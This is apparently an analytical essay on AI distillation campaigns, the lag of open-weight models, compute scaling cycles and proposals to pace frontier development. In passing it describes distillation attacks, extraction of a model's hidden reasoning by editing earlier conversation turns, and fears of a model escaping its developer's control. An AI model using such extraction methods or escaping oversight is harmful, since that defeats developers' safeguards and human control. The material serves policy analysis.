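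The same month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), they called distillation the "critical core" of AI development at six Chinese companies. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and did not estimate how much the companies gained from distillation.

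Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies said DeepSeek had distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had published the original R1 in January 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. They also said Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July, so this data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

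On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of taking part in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July, about two weeks before K3's launch. The campaign can therefore have contributed little to K3's performance, though it could have helped Moonshot's later models.

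### How the Chinese side replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said distillation was common across the industry and Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic's list of accused companies included SenseTime. Tian was right that distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge about fake accounts.

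Beijing called the American claims "groundless", according to Fortune (2026). In July, independent researchers also objected to US officials' claims about Kimi K3, citing the lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that K3 was a product of distillation (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). The researchers' objection was fair in July. Anthropic's September figures are evidence that Moonshot was collecting Claude's outputs, but not that K3 owed its strength to them.

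Moonshot's most detailed reply came on 21 July from Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports Huang's claim that K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the architecture, not from copying an existing model. Moonshot could have made those changes and also trained on Claude's answers, so Huang's denial and Anthropic's accusation may both be true.

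### What open-weight developers contribute themselves

Moonshot says that K3's new architecture made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2. One change reduces the computation needed to keep track of a long text. Another lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Huang also described a new training algorithm that, according to Moonshot, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older methods got out of 40 trillion. Moonshot published some of these methods before K3's launch, so other developers can test them.

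Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for weakening the commercial returns on frontier models, acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His concession carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people saw K3 as a copy.

A rough calculation supports Ball. Lambert assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain about 230 billion tokens, a little over 1% of a 20-trillion-token training set. The exchanges could not have replaced the pretraining that gave K3 its general knowledge, but they could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, since DeepSeek improved the Qwen models with only 4 billion tokens.

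DeepSeek has also done original work. It developed a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates the parts of a text to one another, and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The R1 estimate excludes the compute that OpenAI or others used to produce text that DeepSeek may have trained on. For the same reason, the US agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

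MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. This is harder to explain as copying, because a company that got most of what it needed from distillation could skip the experiments. Epoch AI argues from this that spill-overs do not remove the cost of research. It also doubts that followers innovate faster than the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and can pay more for talent.

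Amazon offers a rough comparison. In Raschka's December measurement, its open-weight model Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has far more compute. American companies have more to lose in court from covertly distilling a rival, so distillation might explain some of Moonshot's advantage. But Moonshot may have better researchers for this kind of work or put more effort into it, and Amazon may be keeping its best methods for closed models.

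### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

If open-weight models have stayed about four months behind, their developers may be nearly as capable as the leaders, or they may be weaker but copy quickly. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how either kind of developer could have the same lag.

Let G be the gap in months. Each month it changes by

g − a − sG

where g is the leader's pace, a is the pace the follower could keep up by itself, and s is the share of the gap that spill-overs close each month. Measuring progress in months of the leader's progress makes g equal to 1. The term sG grows with the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The gap stops changing when

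G = (g − a) / s

A self-reliant follower might have a = 0.6 and s = 0.1, meaning that each month it gains 0.6 months of progress from its own work and closes a tenth of its gap by copying. Its gap settles at 0.4/0.1, or four months. A dependent follower with a = 0.2 and s = 0.2 makes a third as much progress on its own but copies twice as fast, so its gap also settles at four months (0.8/0.2). Any follower with a = 1 − 4s has the same steady gap, including one with no research ability that closes a quarter of the gap each month by copying.

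They differ when something changes. The table starts each follower at a four-month gap.

| Event | Self-reliant follower | Dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| All spill-over stops: gap after a year | 8.8 months | 13.6 months |
| Half of spill-over stops: gap after a year | 5.8 months | 6.9 months |
| Leader jumps ahead by four months: gap six months later | 6.1 months | 5.0 months |

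If all spill-over stops, the gap grows without limit, by 0.4 months every month for the self-reliant follower and 0.8 for the dependent one. If only half stops, both gaps settle at eight months, though the dependent follower gets there sooner. The second case is more realistic for a crackdown on distillation, because spill-over also includes published methods, hired staff and discounted data. Distillation could account for less than half of it, but nobody has measured its share.

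The model treats a and s as fixed, but both could change. Followers that lost access to closed models might spend more on research, which would raise a. Followers in China might also get more domestic chips. Leaders that use their own models to speed up research would pull away faster, so g would rise relative to a even if distillation did not change.

### Events that could tell the two cases apart

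When a developer withholds a strong model from the public, followers cannot train on its outputs, so this is the closest thing to a natural experiment. In the simple model, a follower that starts four months behind and gets no other help needs 4/a months to reach the withheld model's level, which is just under 7 months for the self-reliant follower and 20 for the dependent one.

Anthropic gave only a few partners access to Mythos Preview and saw no attempts to distil that model or Mythos 5. Yet it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks after five months, less time than the self-reliant follower would need.

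However, Z.ai had help from another model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the top model of another American developer. Anthropic did not name the model, but the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability in April and was on public sale. Withholding one model does not stop followers from distilling if they can buy access to another that is nearly as good. The case suggests that followers do not need outputs from the particular model they are catching up with, but it does not show that they could manage without any.

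A cleaner test would need every leading developer to withhold its strongest models for at least six months. If outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute could test both those models and the best open-weight one, the gap between them would show how fast followers move without access to the strongest models. Ideas would still spread through published methods and staff moves, so even this would not reduce s to zero.

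Better protection of reasoning could provide another test. OpenAI did not show customers o1-preview's full reasoning in September 2024, yet DeepSeek's R1 came close to that model on some tests four months later. That looks like evidence that DeepSeek could do this independently, although the US agencies say it had been collecting reasoning from American models since late 2024. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning. From Fable 5.1 on, it also stops new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to extract the full reasoning. If distillation is important, open-weight models trained after these changes should fall further behind, especially on tasks that need long reasoning.

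Such a test works only if the protection against distillation is effective. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that direct collection may be easy enough to stop, but companies can still buy other people's conversations with a model. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. If the gap stayed at four months after a crackdown, the followers might not depend on distillation, or they might have found another source of model outputs.

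A follower's response to a sudden advance by a leader is easier to observe. As the last row of the table shows, a dependent follower recovers faster after such a jump, because it closes a larger share of any gap each month. Cloutier and colleagues found shorter catch-up times in each successive era, which would fit a rising s. But they attribute the catching up to reverse-engineering as well as distillation, and improvements in the followers' own research ability would also shorten catch-up times.

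Comparing Qwen models' progress across skills might help distinguish these explanations. Alibaba's campaign concentrated on software engineering, agentic tasks and kernel development (work on the core of an operating system). If the models catch up much faster in those areas than in others, distillation is the likelier cause, though Alibaba would presumably also assign its own researchers to the skills it most wants.

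The most direct evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with a closed model's outputs and one without, and publishing the difference. DeepSeek's Qwen experiment compared student models with their teacher, so it doesn't measure this difference. A company accused of fraud has little reason to publish the comparison, and closed developers' terms of service often forbid outsiders from training competing models on their outputs. A closed developer could run the experiment with its own models, and Anthropic says its research found that distillation produces significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. If Anthropic published the size of those gains, the starting model and the amount of data, others could estimate how much of s comes from distillation.

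## Whether the scaling cycle offers a good time to slow down

Open-weight developers came closest to the frontier in mid-2024, when OpenAI had barely advanced it for more than a year. No rule had required OpenAI to slow down. Leading developers sometimes do so anyway, because a larger training run has to wait for new chips, a finished data centre and enough income to pay for both. If governments or companies could time a deliberate slowdown for one of these waits, they might lose little. That depends on how long the waits last and whether models stop improving during them.

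### Why training compute grows in steps

Each new generation of AI chips allows a larger training system. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a forecast on the web forum LessWrong, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and one site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation Blackwell chips in 2026.

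A new generation of chips takes years to have its full effect. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra chip for 2027, but Nesov expects companies to install only a fraction of the eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*). New chips also determine which models a company can afford to serve. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, models sized for 2024's training compute become easy to serve at scale only with the Blackwell machines of 2026.

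In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for compute at each level of investment. A "fab" in the table is a chip factory.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
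| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to construction time. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but nobody knows whether the resulting models would earn the money back, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller step and see what the new models earn before deciding on the next. Longer construction postpones that decision. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if the existing trend continued, but around 2035 with the longer construction times.

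These figures are rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and builders open very large sites one building at a time, so the steps are less abrupt than they appear in the table. Developers have also smoothed the steps by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. Runs of more than about nine months probably make no economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, larger runs will depend more on new chips and buildings.

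### Nesov's forecast and the evidence of late 2026

Nesov expects much slower growth in pretraining compute after about 2028, because the money will run out. The table uses the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, with each system's speed at 16-bit arithmetic expressed in H100 equivalents.

| Year | Largest training system, in H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,000 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
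| 2026 | 1.1 million | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | 15 million | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend holds | not given | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the compute grew about 3.55 times a year, partly because chips became cheaper but mostly because companies spent more. Nesov thinks a $140 billion system is just about plausible and a $770 billion one is not, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without more spending, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4 times a year. One year's growth at the old rate would then take

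ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 ≈ 3.8 years.

The industry would need until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028. A reply to the post estimated later growth at about 1.56 times a year, because chip factories would keep expanding. At that rate, matching one year of the earlier growth would take 2.8 years instead of 3.8. Nesov also expected training text to run short. A model trained on the 2028 system might ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest public web archive held about 240 trillion before 2023.

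Spending had not slowed by late 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that the hyperscalers were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Nesov's 2028 training system, at $140 billion, would take less than a seventh of the 2027 sum, so it looks affordable. His 2030 system would cost as much as the hyperscalers' entire 2026 investment. Revenue has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

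Investors became less confident in the autumn. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A fall in share prices in November erased about $3 trillion in market value. Companies may therefore still reach Nesov's ceiling on funding, although the evidence from 2026 does not yet show them doing so.

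### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute investment would keep growing about 2.2 times a year, reduced by the effect of longer waits. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The waits have not slowed OpenAI's spending partly because developers can rent chips that others have already installed, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Renting works as long as other companies have chips to spare, and Epoch AI calls this room for growth "headroom."

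Let the leaders' share of world compute be *s*₀ today, and let their compute multiply by *a* each year while the world's multiplies by *b*. After *t* years their share is

s = s₀ × (a / b)ᵗ

Epoch AI put OpenAI's recent growth at about fourfold a year and the world's growth in 2025 at about threefold. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the compute running at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% after

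ln 4 / ln (4/3) ≈ 4.8 years,

which would be late in 2030. The result is sensitive to both growth rates.

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 5× | 3× | 2.7 |
| 4× | 2.2× | 2.3 |
| 3× | 2.2× | 4.5 |

The growth factor of 2.2 a year combines a 70% annual increase in spending with a 30% annual improvement in the cost-effectiveness of chips. If all five leading developers grow fourfold a year, their combined share of chips rises from 38% to 80% in 2.6 years instead of 4.8. Their share could not rise much further, since advertising, biology and other developers' models also need chips.

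From then on, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as total chip output allows. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

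Training would still not stop when the headroom ran out. Suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled, from 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, and spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year. The stock still grows by a factor of 1.9 in the next year, 1.6 in the year after and 1.5 in the third. Because growth would slow over several years, a lull would have no clear starting month.

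### The argument for slowing down in a lull

The case for fitting a slowdown to the scaling cycle has four premises:

1. Between one generation of training systems and the next, the leaders gain little from more training, so waiting costs them little.
2. Followers catch up while the leaders wait.
3. Chips that are not training new models can serve more users.
4. The chance ends when larger clusters open, because the leaders can then train much stronger models and need the income.

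If all four are true, the time to slow down is after one generation of clusters has finished its training runs and before the next comes online.

Several writers make parts of this argument, but none seems to make all of it. MacCarthy and Klaus come closest. They think slower data centre building will let developers turn to useful applications. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also help the leading companies strategically by giving them time to work through the overhangs their model advances have created. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, argues that a coordinated slowdown would ease the financial strain on developers, who have to pay for both the next round of research and the chips that serve today's customers. There is no public evidence, however, that this is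 why they asked for one. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing as a way to go faster in the long run.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used the same reasoning about safety when pretraining appeared to have stalled. In *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, it urged policymakers to "seize this transitional moment" and invest in research that makes AI more trustworthy.

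### Whether a lull in pretraining is a lull in progress

The best evidence on past lulls is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

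A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. Some of the researchers prefer to use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) noted that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

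OpenAI therefore had a long lull in pretraining. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code and changed how it divides text into tokens during that time. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lull in scaling to the time needed to build data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute by devoting a larger share of it to the stages after pretraining. Applying those new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

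But models improved faster during these years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became dominant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The clearest case is in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. That 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year.

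A slowdown timed for 2024 or 2025 because pretraining had stalled would have interrupted one of the leading developers' most productive periods. Nesov suspected in 2025 that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, which would have limited progress from reasoning training, but no such limit has appeared so far.

There seemed to be another lull in the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August that the companies were "sort of paused" at the frontier, and compared the situation to a motor race behind a safety car. The lull did not last, and the record ECI score rose from 161 in June to 174 in November, an increase that would have taken nearly a year at the earlier pace.

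The leading companies also scale up their models at different times. Nesov expects Google and Anthropic to be able to serve the next size of model to all their users in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI, which lacks large numbers of Google's chips, is expected to reach that scale only once Rubin Ultra is widely installed. A common slowdown would therefore fall during one company's lull and another's busiest months, and the second company would have a strong reason to refuse.

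### What the waiting costs and which chips it frees

If chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, a developer that waits six months to order gets about 18% more compute for the same money. But a developer that has already signed its contracts does not get this benefit. Anthropic has to pay SpaceX for Colossus whether or not it is training anything, so it would gain from a delay only if it could earn money from the idle chips in some other way.

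Customers would use the chips freed by a slowdown in training. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Epoch AI reported a 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026.

How much computing capacity a slowdown would free for customers depends on what the companies stop doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. After a deep cut, that research uses 19% and serving customers uses 51%, so the developer can serve about 2.7 times as much. Customers would benefit, although with demand growing tenfold a year, they would use up the extra capacity in about five months.

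Pausing only large training runs would free far less compute than a broad cut in research. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about 10% of research compute, based on one company in one year. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so pausing its final runs would have freed about 5% of the total, enough to raise its serving capacity by about a tenth if it gave all the freed chips to customers. It might prefer to use them for experiments or more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) implies this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which points out that pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. The claim that freed chips would serve more users is therefore sound for a broad cut in research but weak for the lull that the scaling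 cycle produces.

How quickly followers catch up depends partly on whether the leaders slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal.

### Compute overhang

Research methods pile up during a slowdown as well as chips, and when it ends developers can use both at once.

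OpenAI's own history may be an example of an overhang. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model that ended this period, around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this reading, the loss fell suddenly because OpenAI solved the old problems, applied its stored research and then used chips that had piled up in the meantime. Nine months at the new pace lowered the loss by about as much as five years at the old one. Researchers' use of AI may also have contributed, so this doesn't cleanly measure an overhang, but it does show how fast a leader can move after a long wait.

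The main difficulty with pausing during a lull is the size of the next cluster. A pause that ends before the new cluster opens prevents little training, since developers were waiting anyway, and lets little unused compute build up. If the pause continues after the opening, it prevents much more training, but the full increase in compute is available when it ends. By Nesov's figures, the 2026 system is about 11 times as fast as those of 2024, so the first run after such a pause could be 11 times as large as the last one before it.

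*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that a short, early pause can reduce the time available in the critical window, the range of capabilities in which safety work is most useful because models are close to being dangerous but are not yet dangerous. In a hypothetical example, the window runs from two to six months of progress ahead, measured at the normal pace. Each slowdown below holds back six months of progress, four of which accumulate as overhang, and developers then move at double speed until they have used up the overhang.

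| Plan | Models enter the window | Models leave it | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 2 | month 6 | 4 |
| Six-month pause now | month 7 | month 9 | 2 |
| Six-month pause on entering the window | month 2 | month 10 | 8 |
| Half speed until the end of the window | month 4 | month 12 | 8 |

The immediate pause halves the time inside the window, although it delays its end by three months. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can do with weaker models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before, and that developers might never use the overhang if governments lift the limits slowly or not at all.

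An overhang can also shrink. If a slowdown lasts for years, chip makers sell less and improve their products more slowly, because they learn by producing at scale. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an industry that had gone from spare compute to a shortage, and few chips sit idle when customers are waiting for them. An overhang of unused methods is harder to deal with. Research continues under a limit on training runs, and Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal the results, or that a company that broke the limit could quickly return to near the old trend. It is hard to say how much could accumulate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made compute 12 times as effective and better model designs 3.7 times, a combined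 gain of about 1.9 times a year. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

### Whether to save the delay for stronger models

If companies and governments will tolerate only a limited delay, it should probably come when models are closer to being dangerous. Researchers can then study the failures they are worried about, with better AI tools. Anthropic makes a related argument for slowing down when AI becomes able to develop its own successors. According to Fudan University's account of the argument, progress would then no longer depend on human research cycles and could outpace governments' ability to respond.

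Waiting is a problem because nobody knows where that point is. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They want a slowdown now because control methods, security and public preparation are all inadequate. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. Larsen and Dean propose to start the slowdown in January 2027. They estimate that a 15% cap on the compute for capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress by AI that improves itself) by about a year.

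The scaling cycle doesn't help with this choice. Nesov's funding limit and the end of headroom both suggest a natural slowdown around 2029 or 2030. According to one reply to Nesov's forecast, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use the compute they have. If Pachocki is even roughly right, slowing down would require the least sacrifice years after a slowdown was most needed.

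Slowing down early may not reduce how much delay is possible later, though. A mild limit adopted early would give companies and auditors practice, and governments could tighten it later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* mentions this advantage and also the worry that a government with the power to slow AI would use it when another tool would be better.

### Political support during a plateau

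Nobody seems to have tested whether plateaus make people less willing to slow AI down, but the record since 2023 suggests that they do. The 2023 call for a pause failed at the start of OpenAI's long lull in pretraining, and writers spent much of the next two years arguing over whether AI had hit a wall. AI companies made their own calls to slow down in 2026, after progress had sped up, and Amodei gave that speed-up as his first reason for pacing. The evidence is confounded, because the models of 2026 were also far more dangerous than those of 2023. A public appeal to prohibit superintelligence also runs against the pattern, since it was published in October 2025, before the loss curve turned.

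A financial slump brings a slowdown different supporters. MacCarthy and Klaus think the backlash against data centres was crucial to the Democrats' victories in November 2026, and voters who object to data centres will welcome less building whether or not models are improving. But these voters want limits on construction, which would reduce compute for customers as well as for training. A slump also makes a slowdown easier to attack. Trump blamed November's market crash on the election, though MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI shares had already been falling because investors doubted that revenue would match the spending.

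An agreement made in a lull would be hardest to keep when the next clusters opened. Spread over five years, a $140 billion training system costs about $2.3 billion a month, and its owners would be paying that while barred from using it for the training it was built to do. Companies that had accepted a limit because they had nothing larger to train on would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement, unless a government could enforce it.

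## What a slowdown would restrict, and how it could widen access

Developers would be tempted to break a limit once their next clusters opened, so a workable limit has to cover something outsiders can check. Most proposals published since July 2026 restrict the compute used for research, the quality of the models a developer trains, or the use of new models to build their successors. A limit on research would free chips that could serve more customers, while a limit on releases would keep new models from them.

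### How the types of pacing differ

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit reduces the resources, mainly compute, that go into improving models. A safety gate stops development until the company meets a safety standard. A speed limit caps the rate of progress. Leicht thinks sustainable pacing needs all three in sequence.

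People can want one type of restriction without wanting the others. Someone who worries that banks and hospitals cannot patch their systems fast enough might support a speed limit but oppose any new safety standard. A person who fears a model will escape its developer's control might want a strict gate but not mind how fast models improve after passing it. Leicht expects politicians to act eventually, even if nobody has worked out the details. If nothing better is ready, they may shut down a laboratory, ban new releases or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

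Input limits are popular because compute is easy to measure. They also appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. David Sacks, who accused Amodei of trying to hold back rivals, would like companies to use more of their compute for good products and less for AI that improves itself. Leicht's main objection is that companies could game these limits fairly easily.

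### A floor on compute for outside customers

About a week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an early slowdown, proposed that the US government require developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. Lifland and colleagues suggested that each frontier company devote at least 70% to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with both. A customer share of 100% would amount to a pause, because the company would have to idle any chips it could not use for customers.

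Auditors with about as much access as employees would check the figures. The most obvious way for a developer to cheat would be to disguise research as customer work, for example by having a friendly outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. Companies would therefore have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

The safety share needs a different check, since most research improves both safety and capabilities and a regulator would struggle to separate them. Lifland and colleagues would instead make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay for it alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which makes them less relevant to its real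 models. The group would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and would start with a safety share of about 5%.

The floors have weaknesses that auditors could not fix. During a full pause, a company could still generate data for later training, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A fixed percentage also adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later.

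The rule's effect also depends heavily on what counts as a company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google's cloud business uses half of the company's AI compute, and that search, advertising and other products use about 21%. If regulators counted all of Google's chips and treated those products as serving outsiders, about 71% of its compute would already qualify, and Google could avoid cutting DeepMind's research. A developer without other businesses, such as Anthropic, would have to make the full cut.

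### A cap on capabilities research

In November, Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, proposed capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which is any work that helps make models more capable. The cap depends on a public disclosure that a company would produce in several steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long and with what data.
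2. It converts the chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

Their example of such a disclosure shows where the compute would go. The last column applies the change to an imaginary developer with a million H100-equivalents.

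| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 | +320,000 |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2 | 1 | −10,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 | +70,000 |
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 | −450,000 |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 | 11 | +70,000 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Customer conversations that feed into training count towards capabilities, so the share of compute counted as capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. That frees 460,000 H100-equivalents. About 70% of them go to serving customers, and the rest go to misuse checks and other research. Misuse checks take roughly a fifth as much compute as serving customers, both before and after the cut. Estimates of how many more people a developer could serve should include this compute, because a developer that used every freed chip to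 serve customers would have to check for misuse less carefully.

In the example, the 70% and 25% floors also can't both be met if they are shares of all compute. Idle chips, such as spares and machines awaiting repair, make up 7% of the total, which would bring the sum to 102%. The floors can work only as shares of the compute in use, and misuse checks would have to count as part of serving customers.

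### How much time a cap would buy

A simple calculation supports Larsen and Dean's estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would buy about a year. If a developer's capabilities share falls from 66% to 15%, its research compute falls by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute gets back to the old level after

12 × ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 13 months.

A LessWrong estimate, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, instead considers takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It finds that a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the slowdown follows a power law, a 4.4-fold cut would make takeoff about 3.2 times slower. Six months of progress would then take about 19 months, a delay of 13 months. The agreement is partly luck, since the delay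 would be longer if takeoff would otherwise take longer than six months.

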